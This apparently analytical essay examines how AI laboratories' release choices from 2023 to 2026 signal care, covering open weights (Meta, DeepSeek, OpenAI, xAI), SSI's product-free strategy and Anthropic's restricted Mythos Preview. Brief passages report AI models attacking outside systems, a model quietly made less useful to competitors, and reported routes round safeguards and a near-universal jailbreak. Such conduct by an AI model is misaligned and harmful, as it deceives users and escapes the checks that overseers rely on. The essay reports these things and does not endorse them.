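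## Open weights and laboratories without products, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose different thresholds and exit clauses, but all three accepted that a laboratory should hold back a dangerous model until it had safeguards. Two other release philosophies competed for the same investors and researchers. Meta argued that publishing the weights of powerful models was safer and fairer than restricting them. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people.

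### Meta's case for open weights

Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023 and of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best closed models on many tests. In an open letter published the same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told developers that they could adapt an open model to their own data, run it on their own machines, and stop depending on a supplier who might change the model or raise the price. On safety, he argued that outsiders can examine an open model, and that hostile states would probably steal the weights of closed ones anyway.

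Zuckerberg was open about Meta's commercial reasons for giving Llama away. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* highlighted his complaint that Apple limited what Meta could build for iPhones, which had left him determined not to depend on a competitor's platform again. He also wrote that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not make its money by selling access to models.

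That admission is believable, but it weakens the release as evidence of Meta's principles. Meta made its money from advertising, so publishing the model cost it far less than it would have cost OpenAI. The release also hurt rivals, whose customers could now get a similar model for free. Any company with more than 700 million monthly users still needed Meta's permission to use Llama, a rule that affected hardly anyone except Meta's largest competitors. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, objected that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted how people could use it.

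Zuckerberg's letter committed Meta to being open "generation after generation", but three months earlier he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing models if their abilities changed so much that publishing them became irresponsible. In July 2025 he put this reservation in writing in another open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, where he warned of new safety concerns and of the need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less.

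On 10 August 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay that favoured open models and warned against leaving advanced AI to a few companies or governments. The same day, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer, and said it would give developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open models are important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, asked how Meta expected to control far more capable systems when its existing models had already hacked other companies.

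Either safety or money could explain why Meta released the weights of the small model and kept those of the large one private. In the earlier example about GPT-3, a laboratory kept its weights private if h + s + p > g, where h is the value it places on the harm avoided, s its sales, p the publicity from withholding and g the goodwill it loses by staying closed. If g is 30 and p is zero, a small model might earn 5, with h at 12 for a careful laboratory and 2 for a less careful one. The totals are 17 and 7, so both publish it. The strongest model might earn 100, with h at 60 for the careful laboratory and 10 for the other. The totals are 160 and 110, so both keep it private. Outsiders who see a company publish its small model and sell its large one therefore learn little about how careful it is.

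Meta's earlier releases are harder to interpret. In 2024 s was close to zero for Meta even on its best model, so its decision depended mostly on h. Zuckerberg argued, in effect, that h was small or even negative, because people are safer when many of them have the technology. A careless company and a careful one that agreed with him would both have published Llama 3.1.

### What an irreversible release commits a laboratory to

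Meta cannot recall published weights, so a developer who has downloaded Llama 3.1 can keep using it whatever the company decides later. In this respect, publishing weights is a firmer commitment than Anthropic's promise to pause, which Anthropic could rewrite.

This foreclosure guarantee, in Patell and Guest's term, does not cover the next model. Models become outdated within months, and a business built on Llama needs a good successor more than a permanent right to the old version. Meta could have bound itself by contract to publish the next model, but Zuckerberg only described an intention, which he was free to revise. A researcher who joined Meta in 2024 to work on open models was in much the same position as one who joined Anthropic because of a conversation about staying behind the frontier.

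Mistakes are also more serious when a release cannot be undone, because a laboratory that discovers a dangerous ability in a model after publishing its weights can only warn people. A careful laboratory should therefore test an open model longer than a closed one of the same strength, so an unusually long delay before an open release is some evidence of care.

### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's return to open weights

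On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. The licence let anyone sell products based on R1 and train other models on its outputs. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%. Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history at that point, though its shares rose nearly 9% the next day.

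Anyone could download R1 and confirm that it was good. DeepSeek had also reported spending under $6 million on the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, but outsiders could not check that figure in the same way, and it left out earlier research and experiments. The fall in Nvidia's shares makes most sense if investors believed both that R1 was good and that the reported cost was accurate, and concluded that laboratories would need fewer chips. Investors seem to have found the cost figure more believable because anyone could test the model.

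DeepSeek had no outside shareholders, so it is unlikely to have aimed the release at investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that publishing was more a cultural act than a commercial one, that it earned respect and helped attract talented people, and that a closed model gave only a temporary lead. Recruits seem to have been the main audience. OpenAI's founders had reasoned similarly in 2015.

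Altman responded on 31 January, while answering questions on Reddit. He wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. The remark committed OpenAI to little, and he was speaking to developers who had just been given a strong free model. OpenAI made a firmer commitment in March, when it announced that it would publish an open-weight model.

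The company then postponed the release twice. In July Altman said it needed more safety tests, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI's testers trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to find out what an attacker might achieve. They concluded that even this version did not reach the "high" risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. On 5 August OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence.

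OpenAI's test is better evidence of care than most release statements, because the company spent time trying to produce unfavorable results, and anyone with the weights could attempt the same test and publish a different result. But OpenAI gave up little by delaying the release. The larger model roughly matched o4-mini, one of the company's smaller paid models, and two days after the release OpenAI launched GPT-5, whose weights it kept private.

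Altman presented OpenAI's open models as an American foundation for open AI, based on democratic values. Two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan encouraging American open models, partly to compete with China. Altman was addressing Washington as well as developers who might otherwise build on DeepSeek. Openness had helped OpenAI recruit in 2015, but the company was famous by then and probably needed that help less.

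### xAI's releases and Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk used openness in his dispute with OpenAI. On 29 February 2024 he sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission and becoming a closed company serving Microsoft. At the time, his own laboratory, xAI, was keeping the weights of its chatbot Grok private. OpenAI published the founders' emails on 5 March to rebut him. On 11 March Musk announced that xAI would open Grok, and on 17 March it published the weights of Grok-1, which had 314 billion parameters.

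xAI published the raw model from October 2023, before the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and it did not publish the training data. Eleven days later it announced Grok-1.5, a stronger model, and kept those weights private. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, a month after launching Grok 4, under a licence that barred people from using it to train other models. Each time xAI gave away a model that it had replaced or was about to replace.

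The timing of xAI's 2024 release suggests that it was aimed mainly at OpenAI, and perhaps at a court. Musk could not easily criticize OpenAI for secrecy while his own laboratory was equally secretive. But the release did not settle what he would do with a leading model, and xAI's later choices resembled those of the companies that sold access.

### Chinese open models and the closed laboratories

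A laboratory gains less by keeping a model closed when a similar one is free, because customers have less reason to pay and, as after ChatGPT's release, withholding prevents less harm. In the example above, suppose a free rival cuts sales of the strongest model from 100 to 15, and h from 60 to 10 for the careful laboratory and from 10 to 2 for the other. The totals fall to 25 and 17, both below 30, so both laboratories publish. This may partly explain why OpenAI returned to open weights after R1 and why closed laboratories depend on staying ahead.

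American companies were also building on Chinese work by 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, published a model called Inkling on 15 July. According to *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型* (箫雨, 2026), a Chinese report relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, Inkling's design drew on DeepSeek-V3, and its later training used data generated by Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

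The closed laboratories complained about distillation, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of it in 2026, and the Trump administration vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that used it to extract American technology. In his August essay, Zuckerberg asked the authorities to reconsider, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

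Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it had more to gain from learning from their models than they had from learning from Meta's. In 2023, when Llama was among the strongest open models, Meta's licence forbade using Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models. Meta relaxed that rule the following year. It may have come to its new position on principle, but a company that had fallen behind would also take that position.

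### Safe Superintelligence and the promise to sell nothing

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. According to *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024), they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and a business model "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever said he meant "safe" in the sense of nuclear safety, not content moderation. In 2016 he had told OpenAI's other founders that the lab should become less open as AI came closer. SSI went further and published neither its models nor its research.

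SSI's first investors included the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and DST Global. Gross told Reuters that he wanted backers who understood the plan to spend "a couple of years" on research before bringing anything to market (Business Day, 2024). Announcing that plan early would tend to drive away investors who needed quick sales, so it may have separated patient investors from impatient ones more reliably than it distinguished between laboratories.

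It is less clear that SSI gave up much, since it had no customers in 2024, just as OpenAI had none in 2015. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that going without a product also saved money. SSI had raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals, but they used much of their computing power to serve customers and much of their staff's time to build product features. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised. Sutskever answered that what mattered was how a company used its computing power, and that SSI's rivals split theirs among many lines of work.

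Patel also asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, and Sutskever said "Maybe." He still liked being insulated from the "rat race", but he now saw two reasons to change course. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and people could not understand powerful AI, or prepare for it, until they had seen it. He said that even under the original plan SSI would release its system gradually. He gave safety grounds for weakening the promise, but it is hard to tell whether he did so for safety or because money might run short.

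When Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, their joint announcement still called SSI a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product".

| Date | Laboratory | Raised | Valuation | What outsiders could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | SSI | $1 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| April 2025 | SSI | $2 billion | $32 billion | Nothing |
| July 2025 | Thinking Machines | $2 billion | $12 billion | Nothing |
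| October 2025 | Reflection AI | $2 billion | $8 billion | A coding tool |
| March 2026 | Thinking Machines | Undisclosed, from Nvidia | Undisclosed | Tinker, a model-tuning service |
| July 2026 | SSI | Undisclosed, reportedly about $5 billion from Nvidia | Undisclosed | Nothing |

SSI declined to state its first valuation, and people close to the deal gave the $5 billion figure. Early in 2025 it discussed valuations of $20 billion and then more than $30 billion. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported a valuation of $32 billion in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. Including Nvidia's investment, SSI has raised roughly $8 billion.

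In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever refused. Gross then left for Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive. Refusing the sale is better evidence of Sutskever's intentions than the founding statement was, because he gave up money. But a founder who cared only about money might also have refused, if he expected SSI to be worth far more.

### What an investor can infer without a product

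A valuation implies a chance of success. Suppose SSI would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, ignoring the wait and any later share issues. An investor at the $5 billion valuation would then break even on average if the chance of success were 0.5%. At $32 billion, the chance would have to be 3.2%, more than six times as high. SSI published nothing in the seven months between those rounds.

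Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* attributed investors' interest to Sutskever's record and the company's unusual approach. His record is strong, since he helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the current period of AI, and worked on the GPT models. But investors already knew this in September 2024, so it cannot alone explain the rise in the company's valuation since then. They may have seen something in private, raised their estimate of what superintelligence would be worth, or feared losing the shares to other investors.

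Outsiders could learn almost nothing from the silence of Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Normally, 29 months without a paper would suggest that the research was going badly, but SSI had announced in advance that it would release nothing, so it had the same reason to stay quiet whether it was succeeding or failing. Customers would notice if SSI sold a weak product, so its promise to release nothing protects its valuation from being tested as well as protecting its researchers from the market.

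A laboratory without products can give investors private access to its research instead. NVIDIA (2026) announced its investment in SSI "after obtaining rare access" to the company's closely guarded research, which Sutskever said was worth scaling up. The money and Nvidia's newest machines would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Neither company disclosed the sum, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at about $5 billion and said SSI would probably repay it by buying Nvidia's processors.

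If that is right, Nvidia had a reason to invest regardless of what it saw. If it would invest in 90% of the laboratories whose research will succeed and 10% of those whose research will fail, its decision to invest raises the 3.2% chance of success given above to about 23%. If it would invest in 60% of the failures, because they buy chips too, the chance rises only to about 5%. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, likewise describes Nvidia's praise as an endorsement from a commercial partner, not an independent assessment. Alphabet, an investor since April 2025, was in a similar position because its cloud business had just agreed to sell Alphabet's chips to SSI.

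By August 2026 some investors were reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said that the company would launch its first model within days. By 25 November SSI still had no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), which put the chance of a release or announcement before the end of the year at 3%, and the chance of neither by the end of 2028 at 40%.

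### Thinking Machines and Reflection AI

Thinking Machines also raised $2 billion before it had a product, but outsiders could judge its work fairly soon. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, which lets developers adapt large models without running the hardware themselves. In March 2026 Nvidia made a "significant investment" in the company and agreed to supply at least one gigawatt of computing systems, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

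With Inkling, outsiders could test the company's own model too. It has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time to keep costs down. The company said Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. Buyers could easily have found that out, so the admission was prudent as well as honest. Thinking Machines can afford to give Inkling away because customers may pay to adapt it on Tinker. The company reported good results in tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but said it was still working out how to improve the safeguards built into an open-weight model. Any improvement will protect only people who download the newer version.

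Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in a round led by Nvidia. It promised investors an American answer to DeepSeek. It planned to publish the weights of a frontier model in 2026, keep its training data and methods largely private, and earn money from large companies and governments that wanted to control their own AI. Unlike SSI, it gave investors a planned product and a rough date by which to judge it.

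Nvidia has backed one laboratory that promised to publish nothing and two that promised open weights. All three need its chips, and their release philosophies don't seem to have deterred it.

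## Models shown but not released, 2026

Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without showing the public anything. In April 2026 Anthropic did something between that and an ordinary launch. It published a long account of what its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do, but said it had no plan to sell the model to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations to find and repair flaws in software.

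### Four months or two

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, the day the company dropped its general promise to pause. According to the model's system card, Anthropic had first held a 24-hour review, which it had never done before, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. The public heard of the model in March, when a draft blog post leaked. The investor and blogger Tunguz quoted the draft as calling the model "very expensive to serve".

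The official announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), came on 7 April. The model would go to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could use it to defend their systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic hoped to release other models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

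On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners, but it has extra classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a question about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Both new models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic thus kept its word about Mythos Preview itself while selling the public a model at least as strong on most subjects.

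According to the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Amazon apparently reported a way round Fable's safeguards soon after the launch, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, which in practice meant switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws. The order came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

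Dario Amodei counts the delay from February, and Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported it as four months. The period from 24 February to 9 June is exactly 15 weeks. Fable was released nine weeks after the announcement.

The longer count better measures how much of its lead Anthropic gave up, because its rivals were working throughout. It exaggerates the lost sales, since the February version was an early one and any laboratory needs some time between first using a model and selling it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The shorter count better measures how much of the delay could have improved Anthropic's reputation, because outsiders did not know before the leak that there was a model to hold back. In the worked example of a delay, a laboratory whose warning also advertised its model had to wait at least 3.9 months before outsiders could tell it from a less careful one. Even the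 longer count is slightly below that, though the figures in the example were invented.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's main evidence of danger was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, who test models for dangerous abilities at Anthropic, gave the details in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026).

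Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They also ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause, from 1 for a basic crash to 5 for complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs, all with the latest fixes installed. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model in the evening to find an attack and had a working one the next morning.

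Outsiders could not confirm most of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of some of the secret documents. A hash is a short code computed from a document's text. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, but once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had that exact text in April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

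A bluffing company would not want to make this promise, because outsiders would catch the bluff within months. The hashes are therefore much better evidence than a bare claim. But they cover only the flaws Anthropic chose to include, so they could not confirm the total of several thousand.

Anthropic relied on sampling for the total. In April it reported that security contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89%. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave less flattering results from a larger sample. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved one of those ratings. That still left 1,094 confirmed serious flaws, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing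 the lower figure.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found an improvement over earlier models, mostly in simulated attacks with many steps. HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype*, a copy of an Ars Technica article, reported that the model did about as well as other recent models on individual tasks but stood out in linking them together. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* highlighted AISI's finding that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

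In May, a newer version of Claude Mythos became the first model to complete all of AISI's attack simulations. AISI had estimated in February that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that trend.

Companies that used Mythos Preview on their own software could check its results. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws the model found in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Glasswing partners had a reason to speak well of a model they were receiving free, but Mozilla had to write a fix for each flaw, which it is unlikely to have done if the flaws weren't real.

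These results make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger. They give less support to its belief that it had to withhold the model from ordinary customers, because the need to do so depends on how much harm the delay would prevent. If GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, attackers would soon have had a similar model whatever Anthropic did.

### The case for caution

Anthropic said its motive was safety. Critics suggested that it wanted publicity, was short of computing power, or planned to sell to a few rich customers. A company could have several of these motives at once, and each would lead it to behave a little differently.

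Anthropic broadly did what a cautious company would do, which is to give the model first to people who could repair software, build safeguards in the meantime, and release the model once the safeguards worked. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, as the company noted in a footnote to the system card, and it judged the risk of catastrophe low. Because the decision went beyond the written rules, it is better evidence of how the company's managers thought in April 2026 than compliance would have been, but the company is also free to decide differently about the next model.

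Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, defended Anthropic's decision by comparing it with OpenAI's on GPT-2. He argued that OpenAI's fear was general, but Anthropic could point to a specific danger, because anyone with a credit card could have used Mythos Preview to attack almost any software in the world. Thompson, who is often scathing about Anthropic, also accepted in June that the cautious rollout had probably been justified.

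The timing of Fable's release is harder to reconcile with caution. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. On 2 June its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners and said that Anthropic had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later Anthropic launched Fable and described the safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release".

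Anthropic can hardly have built and tested the safeguards in that week, because outsiders it paid to find weaknesses had already put in more than 1,000 hours. In the June statement it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable's were strong, but they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, and Anthropic admitted accepting this to release the model sooner. A possible innocent explanation is that it gave up precision and kept the standard of strength it wanted. However, AISI had made progress, in a brief test, towards a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any question. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how quickly the company had gone from calling all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version.

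Defenders also had little time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up. The problem lasted well beyond the launch. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

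*The Oracle's Gambit*, a paper on release timing by Landolt and colleagues, favoured giving defenders 24 weeks of early access. The Glasswing partners had several weeks before the announcement and nine weeks after it. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the paper assumes attackers get the full model when early access ends, and Anthropic intended Fable's classifiers to keep withholding its hacking skills from them.

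### The warning as an advertisement

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, argued that the warnings of danger had been a sales technique. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he summed up the routine as "Scare, hype, release" and traced it to the GPT-2 announcement, which some of Anthropic's founders had co-written. Thompson had compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, but added that in the story the wolf does come.

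Anthropic's warning about the model's danger brought publicity whatever the motive, because investors who heard it learned that the company had an exceptional model. Anthropic published a full system card for a model that few people could use, which it had never done before. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Fable appeared just over a week after the company confidentially filed for a share sale. A company seeking publicity would announce the danger loudly, whether or not it was real, and release the model after attracting attention. But an honest company with a dangerous model would also have published its findings, partly to persuade software makers to hurry.

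Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning. It was $380 billion in February, according to Dubach. In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to mitchens84's notes on an interview with Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The valuation had grown to about two and a half times its February level in three months, during which the company's most famous act was withholding a product.

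Revenue explains much of that rise. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current pace extended over a year) grew from $9 billion at the end of December to more than $30 billion at the beginning of April, according to Cravath (2026), a law firm's newsletter. This growth came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the announcement cannot have caused it.

By a rough calculation, the safety warning may explain little of the company's May valuation. The calculation assumes that investors in May paid the same price for each dollar of annualised revenue as investors in February. If revenue was still $9 billion in February, the April figure of $30 billion would justify a valuation of nearly $1.3 trillion, more than the company got. If revenue had already reached $15 billion by February, the April figure would justify $760 billion, leaving about $200 billion for everything else, including further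 growth in April and May, the expected profits from Mythos and Fable, and any effect of the warning. For Marcus's account to hold, the warning itself would have to be worth a large part of that remainder, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the news that the model was good.

### Too few machines, or too many poor customers

In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Thompson offered a commercial explanation for the restriction on Mythos. Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing models, and customers were complaining that Claude had got worse. Offering Mythos widely would have made the shortage worse, especially on subscription plans, where heavy users pay no more than light ones.

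Within two days of the announcement, OpenAI was sharing this interpretation with its investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) described a note in which OpenAI praised its early investment in computing. The note also cited Thompson's suggestion that limited capacity might explain the restriction, according to a longer version of the story in The Edge Singapore. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff that Anthropic had made a mistake by not buying enough capacity and had built its strategy on "fear, restriction" and control by a small elite, according to Universe of AI, a newsletter relaying a CNBC report. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for the same investors, so it had an incentive to present caution as weakness.

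The explanation had independent support too. The leaked draft had called the model expensive to run, and Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, wrote in May that the suspicion had grown as Anthropic's services became less reliable. Anthropic insisted that its motive was purely safety. But when it launched Fable, it included the model in subscription plans for only two weeks and said it would restore access when it had enough capacity. Around that time it was also paying for much more computing, including a deal with Elon Musk's xAI that mitchens84 puts at $1.25 billion a month.

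A shortage of machines explains why Anthropic would keep Mythos from subscribers, but not why it turned away customers willing to pay for each use. A business short of something usually raises the price until demand falls. Anthropic had prices ready, at $25 and $125 per million tokens, but chose to vet its customers instead. The shortage probably affected when Fable came out and on what terms, and made the delay cheaper. In the worked example, a careless laboratory with scarce computing power could profitably copy a delay of up to 20 months, so a wait of two to four months would not distinguish a careful laboratory from a careless one.

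Thompson also suggested that Anthropic wanted a few customers who could afford high prices, and wanted to keep its best model away from companies that would copy it. Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of creating about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Restricting access would make such copying much harder.

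The partner list partly fits this, since few companies can spend more than Apple or JPMorganChase. But Anthropic also gave access to organisations that maintain free software, donated $4 million to open-source security, and in June brought in suppliers of power, water and health care. Most importantly, it sold Fable to everybody two months later at less than half the price. A company protecting an exclusive product would have waited longer. The $100 million of free use cost Anthropic less than it sounds. It equalled about 30 hours of the company's revenue at the April rate, and Anthropic counted it at list price, which is presumably more than its own cost of running the model.

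Caution therefore seems to have decided who received Mythos Preview, while capacity influenced how soon everyone else received a version of it. Thompson makes the more interesting argument that safety and business motives may not be distinct for Anthropic. In June he listed several decisions that the company justified by safety and that also suited its business. It began keeping data from business customers' use of its strongest models for 30 days to detect attacks, and he suspected it would one day train on that data. It also designed Fable to quietly be less useful to anyone building a competing model. After protests, it changed this so that Opus 4.8 handles such requests and the user knows.

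Thompson thought Anthropic's staff sincerely believed that only they took the dangers seriously enough, and that this belief gave the company an unusually close match between its principles and its interests. If he is right, whether the company is sincere matters less to investors and recruits than how strongly it holds its principles. They can judge that only when the principles conflict with its business, because until then a sincere company will behave like a cynical one.

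### Nine departures and nine sacrifices

In October 2026 Amodei argued publicly that there had been many such conflicts. After Anthropic's draft AI bill leaked and drew criticism, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's nine examples of departures from caution.

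Anthropic was designing its own chips, had signed computing deals worth $500 billion, and was spending heavily on computing to speed up its own AI research. It had reported that Claude led 26% of its AI development tasks. The company had dropped its unilateral commitments to stop and added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. It had written to Congress that Claude's attacks on outside systems were best understood as resulting from a misconfigured test, a claim it later partly retracted. Someone at the company had said "you can't do safety from second place". The leaked bill would have overridden significant parts of state law.

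Amodei answered on 21 October. He called the first four ordinary business, defended the two rule changes as necessary flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The table sorts these decisions by the two things outsiders would need to know.

| Amodei's example | Can outsiders measure the cost? | Would a less careful company have paid it? |
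|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Roughly, from his estimate of several hundred million dollars | Possibly, because it also hinders copying |
| Giving 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | Yes, from the share price | Probably not on this scale |
| Delaying Mythos | Only in part | Possibly, if it was short of computing power |
| Strict safeguards on biology | In part, by counting blocked requests | Probably not |
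| Refusing the Department of War's terms | Only in part | Probably not, unless it foresaw the public support |
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law | No | Possibly, to avoid a stricter law |
| Supporting export controls | No | Possibly, to hold back Chinese rivals |
| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | No, beyond staff time | Yes, though probably shorter ones |
| Publishing an essay on AI policy | No, and it was probably small | Yes |

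The biological safeguards are the most informative evidence about release decisions. According to Constantin, Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use them to win customers from Anthropic. Fable's launch confirmed that they were strict, as Anthropic diverted most biology questions to an older model and admitted that the filter was too broad. A company that cared less could have used looser safeguards, as those rivals did. Anthropic also bears the cost of its safeguards again with each new model, although it can loosen the filters whenever it chooses and has said it wants to narrow them.

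The gift of stock is easier to measure. If it amounts to 5% of the company, it would have been worth about $48 billion at the May valuation. It is good evidence that the founders will give up wealth, but it doesn't show much about whether they would delay a model, because it doesn't reduce the losses from any future delay.

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows why it can be difficult to measure what a company gives up, even afterwards. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The refusal put government business at risk, but The Edge Singapore reported that public support for Anthropic had helped cause the surge in demand that overloaded its services in the spring. Outsiders should judge the decision by what Anthropic expected to lose when it refused, which only Anthropic knows. The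 same applies to Amodei's claim that by delaying Mythos the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the lead would have been short in any case.

Amodei observed that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of the nine items on the list, and he was right. This does not prove that the ulterior motives were the real ones, but it does mean that either a sincere company or a self-interested one could have done the same things, so the list is less persuasive than its length suggests. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs had been substantial and did not think any of the decisions was a scheme. He thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them hidden from the public, had left the company little choice.

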